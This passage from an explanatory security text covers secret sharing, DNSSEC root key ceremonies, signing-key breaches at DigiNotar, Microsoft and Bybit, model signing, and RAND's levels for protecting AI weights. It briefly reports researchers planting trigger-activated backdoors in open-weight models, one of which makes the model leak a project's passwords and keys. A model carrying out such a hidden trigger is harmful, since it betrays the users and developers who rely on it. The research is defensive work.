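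The binding factor ties each signer's contribution to one message and one list of participants. This prevents an attack possible in some earlier schemes, where a dishonest signer who ran many signing sessions at once could combine the pieces into a signature on something the others had never approved. The coordinator can also check each z against that signer's public share to identify anyone who sends a bad one. Signers must never reuse a nonce, because two signatures with the same nonces would reveal the signer's share. These protections assume that the attacker controls fewer than k signers, and they don't help honest signers whose screens show something other than what they are signing.

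Official standards are less advanced. NIST issued its final call for threshold schemes in January 2026 to collect reference material and study it in public, as Brandao and Peralta (2026) explain in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*. One class of submissions covers threshold versions of algorithms that NIST has already specified, and another covers everything else. Teams must present previews before submitting a full package, which must contain a specification, an open-source implementation, test results and notes on patents. In *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call*, Brandao (2025) told prospective entrants that they would have to prove their schemes secure against holders who actively break the rules, a much stronger requirement than security against holders who only snoop.

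Twenty-three teams submitted 26 write-ups for the first round of previews, according to *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026), a notice on the project's forum. NIST scheduled 24 talks for the third and last round, between 30 September and 13 October 2026. The full packages come next, followed by the analysis and a report that may recommend further work. A company that will only use a threshold scheme NIST has standardised will probably have to wait years.

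### Making stolen shares expire

A thief who steals one share this year and another next year has broken a 2-of-3 scheme without ever needing two shares on the same day. Shamir's answer was to change the shares often while keeping the secret, by choosing a new polynomial with the same constant term. The holders can do this themselves by adding shares of zero. In the example, they might use the line 9x, whose value at zero is 0:

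- shares of zero: 9, 18 and 27, which leave 9, 1 and 10
- new shares: 1 + 9 = 10, 6 + 1 = 7, and 11 + 10 = 21, which leaves 4

Holders 1 and 2 still recover the secret: 2 × 10 − 7 = 13. A thief with holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one gets 2 × 1 − 7 = −5, which is 12 modulo 17 instead of 13. In a real refresh, every holder contributes a random line of this kind, so nobody knows the total.

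Refreshing limits how long a share stays useful. It also eases the card bureaus' problem with custodians who remember components they used to hold, because a remembered share is useless after a refresh, provided the other holders have destroyed their old shares. The public key does not change, so nobody outside the group has to do anything.

Benaloh and colleagues propose using the same refresh procedure to expel a holder. In their design, an election administrator coordinates several enclaves, which are protected areas of processors, and each enclave holds a share. A dishonest administrator might claim that an enclave had broken so as not to have to show evidence that the enclave had erased its share. Whenever the administrator reports a failure, the remaining enclaves therefore refresh their shares, which makes the missing enclave's share useless even if the report was false.

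Refreshing the shares does not help once a thief has k shares from the same period. The secret itself stays the same, so a thief who has rebuilt it can keep using it after any number of refreshes.

### The key at the root of the internet's names

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that software can detect answers altered in transit. The chain of signatures starts from a single key pair for the DNS root. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2025) is the practice statement for the root's key-signing key (KSK). PTI manages this key for ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, as part of the work long known as IANA.

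The key-signing key is regularly used only to sign the keys that Verisign uses to sign the root day to day. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes how Verisign sends a file of its public keys for the coming quarter, divided into nine slots of about ten days. At a ceremony, staff and volunteers use the key-signing key to sign a bundle for each slot, with its own start and expiry date. The key-signing key can then go back into a safe until the next quarter.

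The ceremony follows a written script, and a staff witness records each step. The required attendees, listed in IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, include two safe controllers, who open two safes in the ceremony room. One safe contains the hardware security modules, and the other contains the smart cards that activate them, kept in locked deposit boxes. Seven volunteers from the internet community, called cryptographic officers, hold the keys to those boxes between ceremonies, and at least three must attend for a module to work. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, they also attest to the wider community that everyone followed the procedure.

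This 3-of-7 rule is dual control with a larger group, and it leaves the root key undivided inside each module. Activating a module takes the officers' cards, the staff, and access to the building and safes, so neither the officers nor the staff can do it alone.

A separate group of seven protects the backups, and this group does use secret sharing. Each recovery key share holder keeps a smart card at a place of their choosing and needs to attend only if a disaster destroys the working modules. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* notes, citing the practice statement, that five of the seven cards are required to recover the master key that decrypts the backups. The higher threshold is sensible because recovery is so rare that gathering five people from several countries is a small burden, and because the recovered key would be much more useful to a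 thief than an officer's card.

Much of the protection comes from people watching. IANA streams the ceremonies on video, lets outsiders attend as witnesses, and publishes the scripts, audit logs, photographs and outside auditors' reports. Its *DNSSEC Information* page indexes these records. Thousands of people can check that a ceremony followed its script. But they cannot see inside the module, so they have to trust its manufacturer and the laboratory that tested it.

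Changing the root key is slow because software all over the world has a copy of the public half. ICANN first changed it in 2018. Wessels and Arends recount in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that ICANN generated the next key in 2023 but had to abandon it when its hardware lost support. ICANN generated another in 2024 and published it in the root on 11 January 2025, 21 months before it was due to take over, to give software time to add it as a trusted key.

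The change took place on schedule, at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that it was complete and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. Most users should have noticed nothing. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) had warned that the exceptions would be people whose code, some of it AI-written, set up its own DNS configuration. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

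This arrangement suits the root key because people use it only four times a year, for a few hours each time. Verisign's keys handle the daily signing, so the hardware holding the root key can otherwise stay switched off in a safe. An AI company could use such a ceremony for its top private key, but not for its weights, which earn money only while they are running.

### The cryptographers who locked themselves out

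In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptology, held an election for three directors and four officers. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* reports that voting ran from 17 October to 16 November. The IACR used Helios, an open-source voting system that adds up encrypted votes and decrypts only the totals. Three trustees each held a private key, and Helios needed all three keys to decrypt the result, so that no two trustees could read the votes without the third.

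Two trustees supplied their part, but the third, Moti Yung, a cryptographer at Google, had lost his key. Nobody could read the totals, so the association cancelled the election, calling the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". It started a new election on 21 November, to run until 20 December. Yung resigned as a trustee and was replaced by Michel Abdalla, whose term as the association's president was expiring.

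The encryption worked, and the first round of votes is still secret. Anyone could see on the public election page whose part was missing. But the rule that protected the votes against two dishonest trustees also let any one trustee ruin the election by accident. Benaloh and colleagues describe a system that requires all n keys as even more fragile than one with a single key, because losing any one of the n makes it fail. The German news site heise online, in *WTF*, observed that the cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

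The association then adopted a 2-of-3 rule and written procedures for trustees. Helios had no k-of-n option at the time, according to *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of Security Cryptography Whatever, a podcast that Connolly co-hosts. Trustees can still create one by hand, using a method from the paper by Benaloh and colleagues. Three trustees sit around a table, and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then has two of the three keys, so any two can decrypt together but nobody can decrypt alone.

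A 2-of-3 rule lets two trustees collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. A reader raised this concern in response to Schneier's (2025) report, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Another reader proposed five trustees with a threshold of three, which would keep the election safe if two trustees lost their keys or any two conspired. This requires finding five people who will look after a key. Ben Adida, who created Helios, told the New York Times that managing secret keys was the hardest part of all this, according to Newser's *Cryptographers' Secret Vote Has One Bizarre Problem*.

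### Choosing k and n

Theft needs k shares, and loss happens when fewer than k are left, which means that n − k + 1 have gone. Raising k makes theft harder and loss easier. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance in a year of letting a thief copy their share and a separate 5% chance of losing it, and suppose that what happens to one holder has no bearing on the others. For 2-of-3, a thief gets enough shares with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%. The same sum gives the chance that two holders lose theirs. Other choices come out as follows:

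| Scheme | Chance of theft in a year | Chance of loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 5% | 5% |
| Three full copies (1-of-3) | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| All three needed (3-of-3) | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |

The IACR had chosen 3-of-3, which under these assumptions would lose a key in about one year out of seven. The true risk was much lower because trustees need to keep their keys for only a few weeks in a real election. Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1, which gives 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 and protects equally against loss and theft. The DNS root uses 3-of-7 for its officers and 5-of-7 for recovery. If only the cards mattered, the officers would almost never have too few to hold a ceremony, and a thief would almost never be able to rebuild the master key under the recovery rule.

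These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent. If there is also a 1% chance each year that a single flaw exposes every share at once, for example because all the holders run the same program, the chance of theft under 3-of-5 rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Under 5-of-7 it rises more than a thousandfold, from 0.0006% to 1.0%. Adding more holders barely changes this risk, and refreshing the shares doesn't help because the thief gets them all on the same day.

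Shared weaknesses seem to be normal. Benaloh and colleagues report that election trustees typically all use the same software, supplied by the organisers. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, the trustees were ordinary citizens who generated a threshold key on devices that officials had set up. The devices then went into safes that the election administrator controlled, along with thumb drives holding spare copies of the keys. Although the key was split among the trustees, one office therefore had custody of all the devices and spare copies. The administrator couldn't switch on a trustee's device without that trustee's fingerprint, but the thumb drives were in the same safe.

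If a volunteer loses a key and the count fails, voters will blame the organisers and the company that supplied the system, so both have good reason to keep copies of the keys. Swiss Post took more care with its national voting system. It put its four keys on machines running four different operating systems, so that a flaw in one would not expose the rest, and the cantons that run the elections hold further keys. However, the teams in charge of the four machines all appear to answer to Swiss Post, and using different operating systems does not protect against an instruction from a common employer. Similarly, if an AI company gave shares of a key to five of its own administrators, on laptops that its IT department can update remotely, a 3-of-5 scheme would protect against a careless administrator but would be close to 1-of-1 against the IT department.

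## Stolen signing keys and the signing of model files, 2011 to 2026

An intruder can misuse a signing key without taking it out of its hardware security module, as one did in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites.

### DigiNotar's forged certificates

Browsers carry a list of certification authorities and accept a website's certificate if its signatures lead back to one of them. In 2011 almost nothing limited which sites an authority could certify, so an intruder at a small Dutch authority could issue a certificate for Google that browsers worldwide accepted.

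The security company Fox-IT traced the intruder's route in *Black Tulip* (2012). The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, crossed its office network and reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July. Those servers had no direct connection to the internet, but the firewall between DigiNotar's 24 network segments had many exceptions. The intruder issued the first forged certificate on 10 July.

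DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module in a highly secured room, and staff had to insert a smartcard to activate a key. The company could produce almost no records of when they had done so. Some servers automatically signed regular lists of revoked certificates, which requires an active key, so the intruder probably found several keys ready to use. The smartcard for one group of certificate authorities, which served retail payments, reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. If so, the intruder could not have signed anything with that group's keys.

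Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates but could not determine whether there were more. The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were stored on servers the intruder controlled. The software may also have been able to produce certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Nobody could trust any certificate from the affected authorities, including those that Dutch law treated as equal to a handwritten signature.

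DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, revoked the forgeries it knew about and thought by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. On 28 August somebody published a forged Google certificate that DigiNotar had missed. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept people's connections to Google. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, though one address can serve many users.

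Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* explains why Mozilla permanently removed the company from its list. DigiNotar had known of the forgeries for six weeks without telling Mozilla, although some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Nobody knew how many existed, and attackers were already using them. Mozilla had at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, at the government's request, but withdrew the exemption after the government audited the firm and changed its mind. Comodo, another authority that had issued forged certificates that year, stayed on the list because it had reported them immediately. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from the EU's cybersecurity agency, records that DigiNotar went bankrupt.

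### Public certificate logs

The forged Google certificate became public seven weeks after the first forgery. Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which they specified in 2013. It records certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for ones they never ordered. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates that lack evidence of logging.

The log operator hashes each certificate to a 32-byte digest, hashes those digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest is left. The operator signs and publishes this top digest. In a log of about a billion certificates, 30 digests are enough to prove that the log includes a particular certificate, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. Anyone can recompute the top digest from those 960 bytes and the certificate. If the operator deletes or changes an old entry, later top digests will be inconsistent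 with the ones already published.

A dishonest operator could show different versions of a log to different people, which is one reason Chrome requires evidence from more than one log. A log also cannot prevent a forgery. It would have exposed the forged Google certificate in July only if someone at Google had been checking the log, but that check would not have depended on DigiNotar's damaged records.

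### Microsoft's consumer key

When someone logs in to webmail, the login service gives their browser a token, a short signed statement of who they are. The mail servers check the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who has the signing key can forge a token for any user.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key, which Microsoft had created in 2016, to get into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft and others link the group to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

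The 2016 key was meant to sign tokens only for consumer accounts. Microsoft ran a separate login system for companies and governments, with its own keys. At customers' request, Microsoft had published the valid public keys for both systems at one address, but it had not properly updated its token-checking software to distinguish between them. The business mail service therefore accepted a token signed with a consumer key.

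Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer keys by hand, but in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after the manual process was linked to a major cloud outage. It had no alarm for keys that were too old. The decision is understandable, since an outage hurts customers immediately and an old key does no visible harm, but it left a seven-year-old key working in 2023.

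Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but could not determine how the thieves got the signing key. In September 2023 the company wrote that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. The State Department, not Microsoft, had discovered the intrusion, using an alert it had written for a mailbox-access log that Microsoft sold at the time as a premium feature.

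Each of the Board's technical recommendations was already in use at one or more large cloud companies. They include:

- replacing keys automatically and often, for example every month
- giving each customer a separate key
- keeping keys in isolated systems such as hardware security modules, where the scale allows it
- recording every token at issue, so that a forged one has no matching record
- keeping logs of access to a key for as long as it is in use and at least two years afterwards

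Under the last rule, Microsoft would have kept its records for the 2016 key until at least 2025, including those from the months in 2021 when the group had access to its corporate network. The rule on recording tokens would also have exposed the forgeries, but it is limited because outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins can't check that company's database.

### Bybit's three approvals

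Both of those attacks bypassed a single company's control of a key. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required several people to approve each payment from its reserve, but it still lost more than $1.4 billion on 21 February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

Bybit used a wallet from a company called Safe that released money only after three people had signed. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice. They used that access to change the code of the web page where Safe's customers approve payments. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reported that the security firm Sygnia found no break-in at Bybit itself.

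Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, took the altered code apart. For most customers it did nothing unusual. When one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a payment, it worked as follows:

1. It saved a copy of the payment the signer had prepared.
2. It replaced the payment with a different transaction and sent that to the signer's wallet for signature.
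3. It put the saved payment back on the page, with the new signature attached.

The other signers then saw the ordinary payment too, and the same thing happened to them.

Bybit's wallet was a small program on the Ethereum blockchain that held the funds and looked up its approval rules at an address stored inside it. The transaction the signers had really signed replaced that address with the address of the attackers' own program. It moved no money itself, but the wallet then followed the attackers' rules, so they could empty it without further approval.

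A signer who studied the request in the wallet might have caught the change. The operation type was 1 instead of the usual 0, but most of the request was a long string of hexadecimal digits, and Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type a few weeks earlier. Three people signed, but perhaps none of them approved the transaction in the sense of NIST's definition of dual authorisation. Threshold signing would have failed in the same way, because all the signers relied on one web page.

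Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet program that can only make plain transfers, which signers' devices could then display in readable form. They also suggest a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed policies. After the theft, Safe added a check that a signature matches the transaction submitted with it.

The same precautions would suit an AI company that requires two approvals before anyone copies weights to a new data centre. If both engineers approve on the same internal web page, whoever controls that page can choose the destination. The second engineer should read the request on a different system that gets its data independently. The copying service should also refuse any destination missing from a list that neither engineer can edit.

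### Signing a model

A company that downloads an AI model needs to know that the file came from the organisation named on it, the same problem browsers had with Google's forged certificate. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) notes that concern about where models come from has focused on training data, with less study of whether somebody has altered the model itself, and proposes simple, standard cryptography as a remedy. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first full version of a tool for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* on behalf of Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems.

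A model usually comes as many files: the weights in pieces, configuration settings, and the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers. Under the OpenSSF specification the publisher signs them all at once. Suppose the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example comes in 400 files of 5 gigabytes each:

1. The publisher's software computes a 32-byte digest of each file.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists every file with its digest. The 400 digests take up 12,800 bytes.
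3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model files do not change.
4. If the publisher uses a public log, the software records the signature there.
5. The recipient's software checks the signature and the signer's identity, recomputes the digests, and loads the model only if everything matches.

Signing each file separately would be weaker, because an attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's configuration and every signature would still be valid. The manifest also speeds up the check, because many cores can hash different files at once. One core hashing 2 gigabytes a second needs about 17 minutes for 2 terabytes, while 40 such cores need 25 seconds if the storage can supply data that fast.

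A server has to check a model file's signature before loading it, because loading the file can run an attacker's code. Publishers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, and opening a Pickle file can run any program hidden in it.

### Ten-minute keys

A publisher can sign the manifest with a long-lived key. The *model-signing 1.1.1* software supports ordinary key pairs, company certificates and hardware devices that hold keys. It also supports Sigstore, an open-source signing service that does not require the publisher to store a key.

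With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account. The signing software creates a new key pair, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the public key to the account. The software signs the manifest, enters the signature in a public log that records the time, and deletes the private key. Someone who checks the model a year later sees that the certificate has expired, but that the signature was logged while it was valid. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the user tells the checking software which identity to expect, such as the publisher's email address, and which service vouches for it.

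A thief who breaks in the next day finds no key to steal. But the signer's login account and the login company's own signing key become as valuable as the signer's key used to be. Somebody with a key like the one Storm-0558 stole could forge a login and obtain a valid certificate in the victim's name. The forged signature would appear in the public log, so a publisher who monitors the log could detect it. Microsoft's customers had no comparable way to detect forgery.

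Signing with a key in a hardware security module does not depend on an outside login service, and it suits a company that doesn't want to publish the time and signer of every release. But the company has to guard the key for years and detect misuse without a public record. A company could combine the two approaches by signing with a key in a module and recording the signatures in a log.

NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in NGC, its online catalogue. HiddenLayer, which helps lead the project and so has an interest in its success, says that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, is also adopting the standard. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, treats signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of a model's history. Adoption is far from complete. Guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026 for companies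 running open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, still had to cover unsigned models.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Microsoft announced the guidance in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). It advises companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves," the two companies write. The guidance also advises companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

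A signature proves a model's origin and integrity, but not how the model will behave. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using only a public dataset and a rented processor. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool, the trigger caused it to disclose a project's passwords and keys. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher planted one backdoor in five open-weight models from different makers and got the same result in each one tested. Some of the backdoors that researchers can now build respond to a general idea instead of a fixed phrase, so a search for suspicious text does not find them.

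A criminal could add such a backdoor to Alibaba's model and offer the altered copy for download as the original. If Alibaba has signed the original, the copy will fail the signature check, however small the change. Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's parameters, which would be 200 million in a trillion-parameter model.

Checking a model's signature does not help if a criminal publishes an altered model under another name and signs it properly. Many people download modified versions of well-known models, which the original maker's signature doesn't cover. If an insider planted a backdoor before release, the model would also carry a valid signature from the genuine publisher. Investigators could then use the signature to identify whose release process to examine, after the harm had happened.

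Companies therefore need separate evidence about how a model behaves. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA released tools for testing model risks that it had developed with Microsoft and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Such tests can miss a backdoor if the testers never try its trigger. A company can at least use a signature to check that it is running the model the testers examined.

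A valid signature also does not prove that a model is the latest version. An attacker who controls a download site can supply an old release with a known flaw, and its signature will still verify. To detect this, the recipient needs a signed, recently dated list of current versions.

### Root, release and operational signing keys

These failures suggest how an AI company should divide its signing authority. The passport system, with its offline country key and document signing keys that are each used for three months, is a good model for the upper tiers. The lifetimes below are reasonable choices, not a published standard.

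| Key | What it signs | Who controls it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline root | Certificates for release keys, and their revocation | Officers from separate departments, meeting in person | Several years |
| Release key | Manifests of approved models and server programs | One team proposes, another approves, and a security module signs | A few months |
| Operational keys | Login tokens, server identities and test versions | Machines, without human handling | Minutes or hours |

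The officers are the issuing authority, and a release key is valid only after they certify it. They could use threshold signing or a ceremony like the one for the DNS root, and either would keep the root key out of reach of an intruder like the one who breached DigiNotar.

The release key has to be easier to reach. To avoid Bybit's mistake, the team that proposes a release should send the approvers the manifest, and the approvers should compute its digest on their own machines and compare it with what the module is about to sign. Neither team should administer the module. Staff should activate the key for each release and deactivate it afterwards, and the module should send its log to a computer that neither team controls.

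No person should hold an operational key. Machines request new ones automatically, so a stolen key expires before it is much use, unless the thief can keep requesting more. Microsoft's experience with manual replacement is a good reason to automate the process from the start.

All three tiers depend on the software that checks the signatures. It must reject a model release signed with an operational key, just as Microsoft's mail service should have rejected tokens signed with a consumer key. It also contains the root's public key, and an administrator who can replace that key on every server can make the servers accept any model file. Changes to the list of trusted roots therefore need the same approvals as a release.

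Sigstore's ten-minute keys also depend on a long-lived root. When the project set up that root in 2021, it gave the root keys to five people and required three of them to sign any change.

### Revoking a signature

If a thief gets the release key, the officers use the root to revoke it and certify a new one. The company then signs its genuine manifests again. For 40 models the size of the example, the manifests contain about half a megabyte of digests, and the 80 terabytes of weights don't have to be moved.

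Revocation works because a forged signature is useful only if others accept it. After Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June 2023 and cleared the tokens its systems had stored, Storm-0558 almost immediately went back to sending fraudulent emails to try to regain access. On 1 September 2011, DigiNotar changed the service that browsers use to check a certificate's status, which in effect revoked all the remaining forged certificates, although some old browsers did not make this check.

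The revocation should also keep legitimate signatures valid where possible. Firefox first treated DigiNotar certificates dated after 1 July 2011 more strictly than earlier ones. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla warned in a comment that an intruder who had made a signing certificate could have forged those dates. A public log, like a trusted timestamp, avoids this problem, so the company can revoke the stolen key from the day of the theft and still accept every signature logged before then.

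Revoking a key does not stop a thief from using a copied weights file, because the thief can run the model on their own machines and leave out the signature check. Microsoft's revocation of the key that opened the State Department's mailboxes likewise did not recover the 60,000 emails already stolen. A signature can even help the thief sell the weights, because a buyer can compare the file with the signed manifest and confirm that it is genuine. Revoking the key would not change the digests in the manifest, so a company that wants to keep a model secret has good reason to keep its manifests secret too.

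## Model weights become a target, and copying changes the rules, 2023 to 2024

On 24 February 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced LLaMA, a family of language models. It offered the weights under a noncommercial licence to researchers, whose applications it approved case by case. Within days somebody had posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a download in which everyone fetching a file also shares pieces of it with others. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

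The largest version had 65 billion parameters. At two bytes each, that is 130 gigabytes, which takes about three hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Meta decided which researchers could receive the file, but each one it approved got a complete working copy and could pass it on as easily as Meta could.

Meta said it would keep its open approach to research, as Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reported. On 6 June, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model through a service Meta ran. The senators accepted that open models help outsiders find flaws and make it harder for a few firms to dominate the field. But they objected that a released model stays available to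 criminals permanently, whereas a company can update or restrict a model it hosts.

Others doubted that weights needed so much guarding. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* cites a Stanford brief that found little evidence so far of extra risk from open models. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, recommended the brief to anyone who discusses weights "like munitions rather than a medium". Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, and also promised to restrict its unreleased frontier weights to staff whose jobs required them. The two policies are compatible, because a company that wants to choose when to publish a model has to keep the weights secret until then.

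### A coworker's approval

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, published on 25 July 2023, proposed a stricter rule. Anthropic called two-party control necessary for securing advanced AI systems and wanted it for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Nobody would have standing access to critical production systems. An engineer who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason, and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic argued that big technology companies already worked this way, that small AI companies could too, and that governments could require it of their suppliers. The company was still putting the controls in place, so the post is better evidence of what it intended than of what it had done.

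The rule protects well against an insider who acts alone, as John Walker did, and against an intruder who has stolen one engineer's password. It would not have prevented the LLaMA leak, because Meta had authorised every copy it sent out. The time limit also applies only to the engineer's access, so a copy of the weights she makes during an approved two-hour session still works after the session ends.

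The French AI company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when a strong model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning each weight was stored in fewer bits than in the original. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it still matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests by users.

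### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

These leaks involved people who had received the weights legitimately. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024, considers everyone else who might want them, and it became the framework that later work builds on.

The researchers interviewed 32 people, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies and most of the rest security specialists from government and industry. They collected possible methods of theft and looked for a real attack that had used each one. They kept a method if they found such an attack, if most of the experts who commented thought a new method likely to work, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The final list had 38 methods, which they call attack vectors, in nine categories ranging from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover.

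*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, defines five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC) and five security levels (SL), each meant to withstand the attacker class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the matching level adds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: encrypted weights, access logs, ordinary good practice |
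| OC2: professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: weights kept only on servers, keys in a management system |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but start inside) | SL3: few storage sites, few people with access, two independent layers of defence |
| OC4: routine operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4: isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
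| OC5: top-priority operations by leading states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: weights on a fully isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. RAND judged that no company could reach SL5 in 2024 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It offered the levels as a rough guide, not a certification standard.

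The experts also estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method. Some of the results are:

- **Finding a less protected extra copy:** 20–40% for an amateur and over 80% for either class of state attacker.
- **Bribing someone:** under 20% for an amateur, 60–80% for a crime syndicate and over 80% for a state's top-priority operation.
- **Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware:** under 20% for a crime syndicate and 40–60% for a top-priority operation.
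- **Military takeover:** under 20% for everyone except the top class, which has 20–40%.

These are not the chances of losing the weights. Each figure is the chance that one operation completes one useful step, usually against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about amateurs. In nine of the 38 rows, only the state attackers score above the minimum. (RAND's text puts this number at eight in one place and about a dozen in another.)

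A syndicate has little chance of breaking into a hardware security module, but a better than even chance of bribing someone who is allowed to use it.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND's first recommendations are to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and to cut the number of people with access. When it announced the study, RAND (2024) said AI companies had not widely adopted any of its priority measures, though all were feasible within a year.

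At SL2, a company may still have untracked copies on its internal network, as long as it searches for copies that break its rules or has some way of preventing them. At SL3, employees can no longer make copies for their own use. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve any new data centre, and they approve a fixed number of copies in advance.

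SL3 also limits how many people can have each kind of access to the weights. At most 100 may run their own programs on them, and only with an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave. At most 50 may work with the weights directly, in a room that has no outside connection and that no electronic devices may enter or leave. At most 20 may make copies.

The risk of theft grows with the number of people who can copy the weights. If each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance each year of stealing them, or of letting somebody else do so through their account, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 63% with 1,000 people and 2% with 20.

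The experts disagreed more about limiting the number of people with access to weights than about most of the other advice. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the weights through narrow interfaces. For example, a researcher who adjusts a model can send in numbers and receive the results of a calculation without reading the weights.

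A security team has to review such interfaces carefully, because an engineer could extract all the weights by repeatedly running a program that returns one. RAND also points out that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings give full access to the weights. Much research depends on these tools, and a company that adopted SL3 would have to rebuild them or move the work into the isolated room.

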